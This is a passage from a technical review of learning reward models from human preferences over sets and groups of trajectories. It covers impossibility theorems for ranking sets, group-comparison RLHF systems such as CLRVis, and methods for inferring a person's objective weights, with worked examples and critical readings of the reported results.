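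In 1984, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets can meet both requirements. The proof is short enough to work through using the trajectories t1 to t6.

The first step shows that only the best and worst members of a set can matter. Suppose t3 is better than t2, and t2 is better than t1. By the Gärdenfors principle, {t1, t2} is better than {t1}. If we add t3 to both, independence implies that {t1, t2, t3} is at least as good as {t1, t3}. The Gärdenfors principle also implies that {t3} is better than {t2, t3}. If we add t1 to both, independence implies that {t1, t3} is at least as good as {t1, t2, t3}. The two sets are therefore equally good, so t2 makes no difference. The same argument works for the middle members of any larger set.

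Suppose that {t4} is better than {t2, t5}. Adding t1 to both sets makes {t1, t4} at least as good as {t1, t2, t5}. Middle members don't matter, so {t1, t2, t3, t4} must be at least as good as {t1, t2, t3, t4, t5}. But the second set only adds t5, which is better than every member of the first, so this contradicts the Gärdenfors principle.

So {t2, t5} must be at least as good as {t4}. Since {t4} is better than {t3}, {t2, t5} is also better than {t3}. Adding t6 to both and filling in the middle members makes {t2, t3, t4, t5, t6} at least as good as {t3, t4, t5, t6}. But the first set is the second with t2 added, and t2 is worse than every member of the second, so this also contradicts the principle. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so no ranking meets both requirements.

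In the same year, Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik proved that a stricter version of independence, in which the preference can't become a tie, fails with only three objects. The first step of the proof above shows why, because {t1, t2, t3} would have to be both better and worse than {t1, t3}.

### Ways around the theorem

Familiar rules are consistent with the theorem because each breaks one of its requirements. The mean satisfies the Gärdenfors principle but not independence. For example, {t5} has a mean of 5 and {t4, t5} has a mean of 4.5. Adding t1 to both changes the means to 3 and 3.33, which reverses the order, because t1 lowers the mean of the smaller set more. Ranking by the best member alone satisfies independence but not the Gärdenfors principle, because adding a terrible trajectory to a set leaves its best member unchanged.

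Another option is to accept an incomplete ranking. Endriss gives a rule that meets both requirements: one set is at least as good as another if its best member is at least as good as the other's best and its worst member is at least as good as the other's worst. This puts A above B, since t9 beats t8 and t2 beats t1. C's worst member is better than that of A or B, but its best member is worse, so the rule doesn't rank C against either set.

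Few applications need to rank every possible set, which also helps. Both requirements concern what happens when a set gains a member, so they rule nothing out if the collection, like A, B and C, never contains both a set and the same set with one member added. Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, notes that arbitrarily large collections of non-overlapping sets can satisfy both. For a general collection, Maly proves that deciding whether a complete ranking that meets both requirements exists for every possible order of the objects is complete for a complexity class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The problem is easier if incomplete rankings are allowed, but still intractable in the worst case. Someone who compares batches of equal size from different sources can avoid the issue altogether.

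Changing the requirements is another option, but many other combinations also fail. Geist and Endriss used a program to search about a million combinations of 20 requirements from the literature, for up to eight objects. It found 84 minimal impossibility theorems, including one for a combination that an earlier paper had claimed to be consistent. *The Axiomatic Approach to Selection from Sets* (Checchi, De Fraja and Verzillo, 2016) gives a more positive result for selections from a common ranked pool. Two requirements similar to dominance and one of symmetry determine a complete order, which depends on the sum of the selected items' ranks. This gives the pooled rank sum its own justification if the symmetry requirement is reasonable for the sets in question.

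### Learning what makes a set good

Labels on pairs of trajectories can't show which rule a person would use to compare sets, or whether they would use any of these rules. Someone who wants varied demonstrations, for example, may prefer a set that wouldn't rank first under any average of its trajectories' scores. A program needs data about whole sets to learn such preferences.

Wagstaff, desJardins and Eaton (2010), in *Modeling and Learning User Preferences Over Sets*, developed a model called DD-PREF, which combines the quality of a set's members ("depth") with their variety ("diversity"). It describes each object by numerical features, which for a trajectory might be speed or distance from obstacles. Each feature has a quality function that scores its values from 0 to 1, a desired level of diversity d and a weight. The value of a set S is

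V(S) = (1 − α) · depth(S) + α · match(S)

Depth is the average quality of the members over all the features. Match measures how close the set's diversity is to the desired level. For each feature it equals 1 − (d − div)², where d is the desired diversity and div is the actual diversity, and the model takes a weighted average over the features. The constant α sets the importance of diversity. When α is 0, the best set consists of the best individual objects.

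Diversity here means how evenly a set's values are spread between the lowest and the highest. If return is the only feature, C has a diversity of 1 because 3, 5 and 7 are equally spaced, while A and B both have 0.82. With a quality function proportional to return, all three sets have the same depth, so a person who wants maximum diversity would rank C first. But {t4, t5, t6} also has a diversity of 1, even though its members are much more alike than C's. Wagstaff and colleagues point out that other measures could replace this one.

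The program learns the model from example sets the person has chosen, not from comparisons between sets. It assumes that feature values that occur often in the examples are good, takes the average diversity of the examples as the desired level, and then adjusts the weights so that the examples score as highly as possible.

In one test, the researchers wrote down four preferences for sets of toy blocks, such as large, similar blocks for a tower. The program was given 40 example sets for each preference, then chose 10 blocks out of 100. At best, its choices overlapped with the ideal sets by 67 to 85 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random choice. In a related test, the value of the chosen sets levelled off after about 15 to 20 examples. Giving some weight to diversity produced the best results for all four preferences. But for real playlists of Mozart and of rock music, choosing the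 best individual songs worked best.

If the program learns only from chosen sets and nearly all the available trajectories are fast, the chosen sets will contain mostly fast ones, and the program will infer that the person likes speed even if they don't. The model also treats features separately, so it can't represent a preference for high speed only when the robot is far from people. And since it gives every set a single value, it can't represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

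### A model that allows cycles

Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard (2024), in *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets*, drop the assumption that each set has one value. Their skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) model, adapted from a theory of choice between lotteries, gives a number φ(A, B) to each pair of sets. A positive number means that A is better, a negative one that B is better, and zero that they are equally good. The formula is

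φ(A, B) = Σ w(S) − Σ w(T) + Σ Σ ψ(S, T)

where S runs over the non-empty subsets of A and T over those of B. The weight w(S) is the value of having the items in S together. The term ψ(S, T) is the advantage of having S when the other set contains T. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the two reverses the sign, so ψ(T, S) = −ψ(S, T).

Their example is a child who likes a pony and a bicycle equally. The child prefers a bicycle with a bell to the bicycle alone, but not to the pony. Giving each present a single value cannot fit these preferences, because the pony would have to equal both the bicycle and the bicycle with a bell. The model fits them with a weight of 5 for the pony, 5 for the bicycle and an extra 1 for the bicycle and bell together, plus a ψ of −1 for the bicycle and bell against the pony. The bicycle with a bell then beats the plain bicycle by 6 − 5 = 1 but ties with the pony,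 at 6 − 5 − 1 = 0. The simulated teacher in the LiRE experiments had the same pattern of ties, which invalidated the inference from one tier to the next.

For sets of equal size, the model includes two of the earlier rules as special cases. If each trajectory's weight is its return and every ψ is zero, φ ranks sets by their mean return. If all the weights are zero and ψ is 1 for a better trajectory against a worse one, φ is the number of cross-pair wins minus losses. This difference is 5 − 4 = 1 for A against B, B against C and C against A, so the model reproduces the cycle.

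Gilbert and colleagues proved that some version of the model can fit any pattern of preferences between sets. This flexibility is a risk when labels are scarce, because the model may fit the observed comparisons without learning anything about unseen ones. With nine trajectories there are 511 non-empty subsets and 130,305 possible ψ values. If the model uses only single trajectories, it needs 9 weights and 36 ψ values. The learning method therefore starts from a limited list of subsets. It first minimises the errors on the observed preferences, then keeps the weights small, and finally keeps the ψ terms small, so that it uses opponent-specific effects only where ordinary values don't suffice.

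In a test on preferences between sets of up to six items, generated from a random SSB model, learned models that included pairs of items scored above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. This shows how compactly the model can reproduce known preferences, not how well it predicts new ones. The method also requires the strength of each preference and assumes error-free observations, both of which are difficult to get from a person's quick choices.

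The researchers also applied the model to 81,272 matches of the video game *League of Legends*, treating single characters and pairs of characters as the sets. They estimated how often teams with one set beat teams with another, and recorded a preference only if a 90 per cent confidence interval for the win rate excluded one half. The same precaution would suit sampled win rates between sets of trajectories. However, thousands of automatically recorded matches are much easier to collect than human judgements. The SSB parameters are specific to particular items, so unlike DD-PREF, the model can't evaluate a set that contains a new trajectory. If the model's preferences form a cycle, choosing a winner requires a further rule.

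## One label for two groups of trajectories

Estimating a cross-pair win rate takes many labels on single trajectories to reach one conclusion about two sets. In a group comparison, the person instead looks at two sets and says which is better, and a program turns that one label into preferences between their members.

The simplest way to use one label for two groups is to apply it to every pair that takes one trajectory from each group. If the person prefers a group of m trajectories to a group of n, the program records m × n pairs, and in each of them the trajectory from the preferred group wins. With two groups of eight, one answer gives 64 pairs. The person also sees 16 different trajectories, so a group comparison can raise feedback efficiency without the loss of sample diversity that comes with ranked lists. However, the person has more to watch before answering, and some of the copied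 preferences may be wrong.

### What copying gets wrong

Suppose the person compares A = {t2, t4, t9} with B = {t1, t6, t8} and says that A is better, perhaps because it contains the best trajectory. Copying this answer has the following result for the nine cross pairs:

| Copied preference | over t1 | over t6 | over t8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| t4 | right | wrong | wrong |
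| t9 | right | right | right |

Four of the nine pairs are wrong, so faithfulness is 5/9, or 56 per cent. For a person who always prefers the higher return, the faithfulness of copied labels equals the preferred set's cross-pair win rate. Faithfulness can fall below one half if the person judges groups by their average return. The set {t1, t2, t9} has a higher mean return than {t3, t4}, 4 against 3.5, but copying that preference to every cross-pair gets four of the six wrong.

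Wrong pairs can outweigh the right ones in training, because the Bradley–Terry loss grows with the size of the mistake. If a reward model predicted the true returns of all six trajectories in A and B, the nine copied pairs would give it a loss of 16.9. A model that predicted the same return for everything would have a loss of 6.2. Training on this label alone would therefore make a correct model worse. Because A, B and C form a cycle, deriving "A is better than C" by transitivity and copying it would add five more wrong pairs.

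### Tight groups, far apart

The copied labels are all correct if every member of the preferred group is better than every member of the other. For example, the nine trajectories can be split into {t1, t2, t3}, {t4, t5, t6} and {t7, t8, t9}. Three group labels then correctly order 27 of the 36 pairs, for a feedback efficiency of 9. The other nine pairs lie inside the groups, so comparing these groups can't order them.

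If the two groups' returns overlap only a little, copying the group label to each pair produces few wrong labels. When both groups have normally distributed returns with the same standard deviation, copying gets 24 per cent of pairs wrong if the means are one standard deviation apart, 8 per cent if they are two apart, and about 2 per cent if they are three apart. The error rate depends only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation helps as much as doubling the gap.

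One outlier can produce wrong labels from an otherwise clear comparison. If the person prefers {t1, t8, t9} to {t2, t3, t4}, copying that preference to every pair mislabels the three pairs that include t1. If the person first moves t1 to the other group, the comparison gives eight pairs, all labeled correctly.

Tight groups can also make the person's answer more reliable. Suppose two clips differ in return by 1, and the person misjudges each clip by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The person picks the worse clip 24 per cent of the time. With two groups of four such clips, the errors partly cancel, and the person picks the worse group only 8 per cent of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the person considers all eight clips. If so, a copied label is more likely to match the true returns than a direct answer about the same pair.

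### CLRVis: ranking clusters of states

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, tested full copying in a system called CLRVis. It asks about single states, shown as still images, instead of trajectories:

1. The current policy acts in its environment, and the program takes 2,000 states from its episodes.
2. The program draws the states as points on a flat map, using a technique called t-SNE. States that look alike or have similar predicted rewards tend to lie close together.
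3. The person moves the mouse over the points to see the images, circles several clusters of states that seem about equally good, and types in the order of the clusters.
4. The program copies this order to every pair of states from different clusters, and trains the reward model on the pairs. The policy then trains on the new rewards, and the cycle repeats.

One ranking of five clusters with 20 states each would give 4,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues didn't expect to save human time on that scale, because many of the pairs are similar and add little information. They had also tried asking people to give each cluster an average reward, which people found hard, and to compare two clusters at a time, which worked less well than ranking several.

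Their baseline was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that compares two single states at a time. They simulated the answers for both methods and assumed that every baseline answer was right and took three seconds. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, the baseline took 3,345 seconds of human time to reach its best result, about 2.5 times as long as the 1,330 seconds CLRVis took to match it. For a simulated cheetah that had to stand upright, the baseline took 12,489 seconds and CLRVis 1,800, a factor of about 7. On a third task, in which a swimming robot had to curl into a horseshoe, both methods quickly did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

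The simulated CLRVis user made mistakes because it ranked clusters by their average reward and applied that ranking to every trajectory in them. The researchers therefore expected the error-free baseline to match or overtake CLRVis in the long run, but it finished slightly behind. However, the simulated user avoided sets like A and B, because it discarded clusters whose rewards varied a lot and chose from the rest at even intervals from worst to best.

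Zhang and colleagues also ran CLRVis with a real person on Reacher and on the swimming task, three times each. The results were similar to or better than those with the simulated user. CLRVis can't show movement, however. A person can judge from a still image whether a cheetah is upright, but has to see the movement to judge a backflip.

### Why a later system copies fewer pairs

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to one-second video clips. They first used all m × n pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the predicted reward although much better behaviour exists. Their system therefore draws only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, max(m, n), and uses every clip at least once. For two groups of eight clips, this gives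 8 pairs instead of 64.

This doesn't make the copied preferences more faithful on average. For A and B, the program would draw three pairs, with each trajectory in exactly one of them. One or two of the three are wrong, depending on the matching, and the average over all six matchings is again four in nine. But sampling does reduce the weight of a group label. A label on two groups of eight counts eight times as much as a label on a single pair, whereas with full copying it counts 64 times as much, although all 64 pairs depend on the same answer.

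An example in the study's preprint suggests why this weight could matter. Early in training, a robot learning to walk mostly falls over, and the obvious comparison is between standing and lying on the ground. A reward model trained only on such comparisons teaches the robot to stand still, so the person also has to make less obvious ones, such as crawling forward against lying still. If one easy answer about large groups produces dozens of pairs, those pairs can outweigh the finer comparisons.

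Kompatscher and colleagues attribute the stuck policies to overfitting but give no figures for the two ways of making pairs. CLRVis sometimes got stuck too, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that the states on the map were too similar. They switched to random actions partway through each episode, which gave the person more varied states to rank, and kept all the cross pairs. The two remedies could well be complementary.

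### Finding groups to compare

The 2025 system sorts the clips into groups before the person sees them. It uses dynamic time warping to measure how different two clips are. This method stretches and compresses the two sequences in time, so the same movement at different speeds still counts as similar. Hierarchical clustering then joins the most similar clips into small groups, and the small groups into larger ones, until all the clips form a single tree.

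In CLRVis, the person has to do this grouping by finding clusters on the map. Kompatscher and colleagues ran ten tests in an environment with a known reward to compare the two approaches. Groups from the tree varied significantly less in true return than groups from a t-SNE map or from principal component analysis, another way of drawing such a map. However, the tree groups clips by how they move rather than how good they are, and a clip in which a robot just reaches its target can look much like one in which it just misses.

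The person works with two linked views. One shows the tree as a circular chart, with single clips in the innermost ring and larger groups further out, so one click selects a whole group. Coloured lines connect clips the person has already compared, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons. The other view plays the clips of the two selected groups side by side. Before answering, the person can remove a clip or move it to the other group, which is how they would handle an outlier such as t1 in the earlier example. The chart hides the reward model's predictions so they can't influence the answer.

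The suggestions come from a score for each pair of groups g₁ and g₂, which Kompatscher and colleagues spell out in the preprint:

s(g₁, g₂) = v_inter / (r · v_intra + ε)

The variances in this formula measure disagreement between three reward models that start from different random settings. The term v_inter is the average disagreement over all pairs with one trajectory from each group, and v_intra is the average over pairs within each group. The ratio r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the average disagreement is 0.6 across two groups and 0.2 within them, groups of equal size score 3. If one group is twice as large as the other, the score drops to 1.5.

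A high score therefore means that the groups are similar in size and that the models disagree about which group is better but agree about how trajectories within each group compare. It doesn't guarantee that the members of each group are equally good. For example, all three models might agree, correctly, that t9 is far better than t2 and t4, which would give set A a low v_intra even though its returns are widely spread. The method relies on the clustering and the person who edits the groups to keep each group's members similar.

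### Simulated users on six tasks

Kompatscher and colleagues compared three simulated users on six tasks, with 400 comparisons and five runs for each. The first user compared single pairs, chosen where the reward models disagreed most. The second compared groups of up to eight clips, chosen by the score above. The third, the interactive user, also compared groups but chose them by their true average returns, so that the comparisons were spread evenly from bad behaviour to good.

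All three users judged by the true return plus random noise, and the two groupwise users preferred the group with the higher average. The table shows the average true reward of the final policies and its standard deviation. Higher rewards are better, including on Reacher, where all rewards are negative.

| Task | Single pairs | Groups chosen by score | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
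| HalfCheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
| GridWorld | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |

The interactive user did better than single pairs on every task, though by only about 1 per cent on MountainCar and GridWorld. To combine the tasks, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. On this scale, they report that the interactive user gained a statistically significant 69.34 per cent over single pairs (p = 0.009). Groups chosen by the score alone gained 41.3 per cent, which was not significant (p = 0.11). The 28.0 per cent difference between the two groupwise users wasn't significant either.

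These percentages are hard to interpret. They add up exactly (41.3 + 28.0 = 69.3), so the last one can't be a percentage of the result for groups chosen by the score. All three may be differences on the rescaled axis. In any case, the headline figure doesn't mean the robots collected 69 per cent more reward on a typical task.

The simulation also avoided the worst cases of copying, because the simulated user skipped a comparison when the returns of the two groups overlapped too much. The simulated user would probably have skipped sets like A and B, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a person compares such sets anyway.

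### The same number of pairs

The groupwise users had more pairs to train on. On average, single comparisons gave 400 pairs, interactive groups 690 and groups chosen by the score 1,209. To find out how much the extra pairs mattered, Kompatscher and colleagues repeated the simulation with the number of pairs held equal. The average rescaled rewards were:

- 0.582 for single pairs
- −0.003 for groups chosen by the score
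- 0.920 for interactive groups

Groups chosen by the score now did significantly worse than single pairs (p = 0.035). A pair copied from a group label was therefore less useful than a pair the simulated user had judged directly, and the method's earlier advantage depended on having three times as many pairs. This fits the problems described above, because copied pairs can be wrong and several repeat the same answer.

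The researchers call the test unrealistic, since the purpose of group comparisons is to produce more pairs. The groupwise user also got fewer questions, because at three pairs per comparison, 400 pairs take only about 130 answers. The test is therefore fair for judging the value of a pair but not of an answer.

Interactive groups still did better than single pairs, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.078). They did significantly better than groups chosen by the score, so the choice of groups made a large difference. But the simulated interactive user chose groups by true return, which the reward model is supposed to learn and a real person can only estimate by watching clips. The user who compared single pairs had no such help in choosing them. Without a test in which that user also picks pairs by true return, we can't tell how much of the interactive gain comes from comparing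 groups and how much from using true return to choose what to compare.

### Ten experts with the real interface

In the user study, ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning received half an hour of training and then taught Hopper to move forward, once with single pairs and once with the interactive system. The researchers balanced which tool came first. Participants gave feedback for 21 minutes with each tool, in seven rounds of three minutes, and the reward model and policy were trained between rounds. The researchers asked them to follow the system's suggestions about two thirds of the time and to find their own comparisons for the rest.

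| | Single pairs | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pairs per expert | 204 | 381 |
| Pairs that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The interactive system produced 86.7 per cent more pairs in the same time. Nine of the ten experts produced more with it, though their gains varied widely, and one went from 202 pairs to 584. The tenth dropped slightly, from 235 to 226. An earlier master's thesis on the approach, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported a similar gain of 71.2 per cent, also with a lower error rate.

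The error rates are the best evidence on the accuracy of copied labels. About nine in ten pairs from interactive sessions agreed with the true reward, far more than the five in nine for A and B, so the experts must mostly have compared groups that were fairly uniform and well separated. However, the researchers checked the pairs against the reward function, not the experts' direct answers. They had also told the experts to judge by movement to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. Someone judging by personal taste might form groups that are uniform in one respect and mixed in another.

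The error rate was lower, but there were more pairs in total, so each session still had more wrong pairs, roughly 41 instead of 26. Even so, the policies were better on average, and seven of the ten experts got a better one from the interactive system. Some experts got worse policies despite supplying more pairs. The sample was small, so the researchers don't claim statistical significance for the improvement.

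The experts rated the interactive system as more efficient and more useful but harder to use. The expert whose policy scored highest said the system let him compare more clips at once but was more mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for attentive, well-trained users and for fewer than 200 clips per round. They acknowledge that outliers could in theory make group labels less accurate than single ones, and say more research is needed on when this happens.

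### Training on the group label itself

A program can also fit the reward model directly to the statement that one set is better than another, without copying the label to particular pairs. Two methods for training language models do this with sets of responses, and their formulas also apply to the returns of trajectories.

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) imagines drawing one item from both sets together, where an item's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score. The probability that the first set is better is the chance that the drawn item belongs to it:

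P(A ≻ B) = Σ exp G(a) / [Σ exp G(a) + Σ exp G(b)]

The sums run over the members of A and B. With one member in each set, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) instead averages the scores in each set and compares the averages. With a logistic link, the probability for trajectories would be

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(Ḡ(A) − Ḡ(B)))]

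where Ḡ is the mean return of a set. For the true returns of A and B, the first formula gives 0.71, because the exponential function puts most of the weight on t9. The second gives 0.5, because the means are equal. The choice of formula is therefore also a choice between rules for comparing sets, with the first close to ranking them by their best member.

Neither formula penalizes correct returns the way copying does. If the person prefers A, a model with the true returns has a loss of 0.35 under the first formula and 0.69 under the second, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts equal returns everywhere. The label also provides less detail, since a model can fit it by raising the predicted return of t9 alone and learn nothing about t2 or t4. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) gets more information from a group label by generating each group from a single set of reward weights, so the answer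 is about the weights rather than separate pairs.

Fitting the label directly also works for preferences that exist only between sets. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* gives the example of a language model that should pick a random digit. People can prefer a set of varied digits to a set of identical ones without preferring any digit to another. If someone chose a set of robot demonstrations for its variety, copying that choice to the cross pairs would attribute preferences to the person that they don't have between individual trajectories.

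## Comparing policies through the trajectories they produce

The sets to be compared are often trajectories sampled from two policies. One trajectory from each is enough if each policy always produces the same one, but when outcomes are random, a single trajectory from each can make the worse policy look better.

Suppose policy P produces t8 60 per cent of the time and t1 otherwise, while policy Q always produces t6. P has an average return of 5.2 and Q has 6, so a person who judges policies by their average return prefers Q. But if that person sees one random trajectory from each, P looks better 60 per cent of the time. Asking about more single pairs doesn't help, because the answers give only the order of t8, t6 and t1, and the averages also depend on the gaps between their returns.

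In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) use a similar case to argue that people should compare policies through sets of trajectories. They also prove how few such comparisons a program needs, under strong assumptions about the person.

### A person with hidden weights

The model has k objectives. For a delivery robot, these might be speed and smoothness. Each step of a trajectory τ earns k separate rewards between 0 and 1, and the return Φ(τ) is a list of k totals. The value V(π) of a policy π is the average of Φ(τ) over the trajectories it produces, so it is also a list of k numbers. The person has a hidden weight for each objective, none of them negative, and the policy's worth to that person is

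w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + … + w_kV_k(π)

The person prefers the policy that is worth more if the difference exceeds a threshold ε, and otherwise answers "indistinguishable". Doubling all the weights doesn't change which policy is best, but it doubles every difference relative to ε, so larger weights mean the person can distinguish more similar policies. Unlike in the Bradley–Terry model, the person's answers are deterministic.

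The program has an accurate model of the environment and can compute the best policy for any weights, so it only has to learn the weights.

### Replacing a policy with k + 1 trajectories

Few people could judge a policy from a table of states and actions, so Shao and colleagues show the person a weighted trajectory set. It contains at most k + 1 trajectories that the policy can produce, with weights that add up to 1, and the weighted average of their returns equals V(π) exactly. In one of their examples, a road to the airport takes 40 minutes 90 per cent of the time and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

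Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees that such a small set exists. The following example shows why. A delivery robot with two objectives takes one of four routes at random, and the program reduces them to three:

| Route | Speed | Smoothness | Probability | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

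The returns of routes a and b add up to 10 for speed and 10 for smoothness, as do those of c and d. The program can therefore move equal amounts of weight from a and b to c and d without changing the average. It moves 0.2 from each, which eliminates route a and leaves the average at 4.8 for speed and 5.4 for smoothness.

Such a shift is always possible with k + 2 trajectories, because there are k + 2 weights to adjust and only k + 1 quantities to preserve (the k averages and the total weight). The program repeats the shift until k + 1 trajectories remain.

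But a policy can have far too many trajectories to list. With 100 states and 20 steps, there may be up to 10⁴⁰. The program avoids listing them by building trajectories one step at a time:

1. It lists the possible first steps of the policy. To each, it assigns the rewards so far plus the average rewards still to come.
2. It compresses this list to at most k + 1 beginnings, as in the table.
3. It extends each beginning by every possible next state and compresses the list again.
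4. It repeats this until the trajectories have their full length.

With three objectives and 100 states, the program never handles more than 400 beginnings at once.

A random sample of trajectories would be simpler, but it can miss rare events. If a car crashes once in 1,000 trips, a sample of 50 trips will contain no crash 95 per cent of the time, and a person who cares only about safety will have no basis for a choice. If safety is one of the objectives, the exact set must include a crash, with a weight of 0.1 per cent. The model assumes that the person will give this small weight its proper importance.

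### How the comparisons locate the weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each objective, the program computes the policy that does best on it alone. The person compares these k policies, and the winner becomes the benchmark.
2. The program chooses up to k − 1 further policies whose values are as different as possible from those already chosen. This step needs no answers from the person.
3. For each further policy, the program finds out how much it is worth relative to the benchmark. It does this by diluting one of the two with a policy that does nothing and is worth zero, until the person can't tell them apart.
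4. The resulting ratios give a system of linear equations. The program solves it for the weights and computes the best policy for them.

The third step is needed because a plain comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much. Suppose the robot's user has weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for smoothness, with a threshold of 0.1. A policy that always takes route a is worth 5.6 to this person, and one that always takes route b is worth 4.4. The first wins and becomes the benchmark. The ratio must then be below 1, so the search can start at one half:

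| Chance that the benchmark runs | Worth of the diluted benchmark | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | route b is better |
| 0.75 | 4.20 | route b is better |
| 0.875 | 4.90 | diluted benchmark is better |
| 0.8125 | 4.55 | diluted benchmark is better |
| 0.78125 | 4.375 | indistinguishable |

The program estimates that route b is worth about 0.78 times as much as route a. Solving the equation gives weights of 0.602 and 0.398, very close to the true ones. With these weights, the best policy is always to take route c, which is worth 6. This is the person's favourite policy, and the program found it after six answers, none of which concerned route c.

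In general, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k log(k/ε). With five objectives and a threshold of 1 per cent of the benchmark's worth, a direct count using the paper's wider starting range gives at most 48 comparisons. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 per cent raises this maximum to 64.

The guarantee on the final policy improves more slowly. For one version of the method, Shao and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most a constant times k^(13/6) ε^(1/3), so halving this bound requires reducing the threshold ε by a factor of eight. They don't know whether a better bound exists. The threshold is also a property of the person, so asking more questions can't reduce it.

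The procedure has no protection against mistaken answers. If the user in the example wrongly preferred the diluted benchmark in the first row, the program would search only below 0.5. Every mixture there is worth less than 2.8, so the user would prefer route b each time. Without an answer of "indistinguishable", the search as written would never end.

The questions are also strange. In the last row, the user must compare a robot that always takes the smooth route with one that takes the fast route 78 per cent of the time and otherwise stays put. Shao and colleagues suggest that the same method could find someone's ideal coffee, with water as the do-nothing option. But the calculation relies on the person finding half-strength coffee exactly half as good as full-strength coffee, and they may find it undrinkable.

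### Removing parts of the weight space

*Promptable Behaviors* uses the same kind of weights but more natural questions. Its first author, Minyoung Hwang, also led the work on SeqRank. A robot has to find an object, such as an apple, in a simulated home. The five objectives are saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe.

The researchers trained a single policy that takes the weights as an input. They drew new weights at random for every training episode, so the policy learned to behave differently for different weights. A user can then change the policy's behaviour by supplying new weights, without further training.

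To find a person's weights, the program asks about groups of trajectories:

1. It produces two groups, each from its own weight setting. In the paper's more detailed version, each group's weights come from one region of the possible weights.
2. The person says which group is better.
3. The program rules out the region that belongs to the losing group.
4. After several questions, it chooses the remaining weights that best explain all the answers under the Bradley–Terry model.

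If only speed and smoothness are weighted, one group of trajectories might come from speed weights above 0.6 and the other from speed weights below 0.4. If the person prefers the first group, the program discards every speed weight below 0.4.

Larger groups make the program less likely to discard the right region by mistake. In the paper's analysis, each pair contains one trajectory from each group, and a group wins if the person prefers its trajectory in more than two thirds of the pairs. The chance of a wrong answer is then at most 5 per cent for groups of five and, by the same calculation, can reach 11 per cent for groups of two. These figures assume that the program can construct pairs with suitable differences in return. Errors also accumulate, because the program doesn't restore discarded regions. At 5 per cent per question, the chance of at least one mistake in ten questions is 40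 per cent.

### The measured gain

The researchers collected feedback from people for five scenarios, such as a user being late for a meeting or not wanting to wake a sleeping child. They then compared the inferred weights with weights set by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions.

| Method | Answers | Trajectories shown | Similarity to expert weights |
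|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 |

Ten answers about groups of five did almost as well as 500 about single pairs, and people had a tenth as many trajectories to watch. However, the result for 50 single pairs is suspiciously low. Several of the paper's examples of expert answers give 0.6 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others. Equal weights for all five objectives would have a similarity of 0.71 to such an answer, without asking the person anything. The paper also reports how concentrated the inferred weights are, and the value is 0.8 for all the single-pair results. The ordinary Gini index is 0.8 when one of five objectives has all the weight, so the fit may often have put everything on the wrong objective. A method that kept the weights more moderate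 might have made single pairs look much better.

In the human evaluation, participants read one of the five scenarios and saw two trajectories. The program had produced one with the weights inferred for that scenario and the other with the weights inferred for a different one. Participants chose the trajectory they thought suited the scenario better. The win rate is the share of cases in which they chose the one produced with that scenario's weights. Random guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

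| Source of the weights | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 50 single pairs | 0.552 |
| One demonstration by a person | 0.556 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.588 |
| A written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.600 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.650 |

The headline figure in *Promptable Behaviors*, that group comparison is 17.8 per cent better than pairwise comparison, is the relative difference between 0.650 and 0.552. The absolute gain is about 10 percentage points. The paper doesn't state how many people took part or give a margin of error. If the judgements were independent, a difference of this size would need about 190 judgements per method to be statistically significant. Participants also judged according to a scenario they had read, so the test doesn't measure how well the weights match anyone's own preferences.

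### What linear weights save

Both methods need few answers because they assume that preferences are linear in objectives specified in advance. With five objectives, only four numbers are unknown, since the overall scale doesn't affect which policy is best. A neural reward model also has to learn from the labels which features matter. Once the program has estimated the weights, it can also rank policies that the person has never seen, as with route c.

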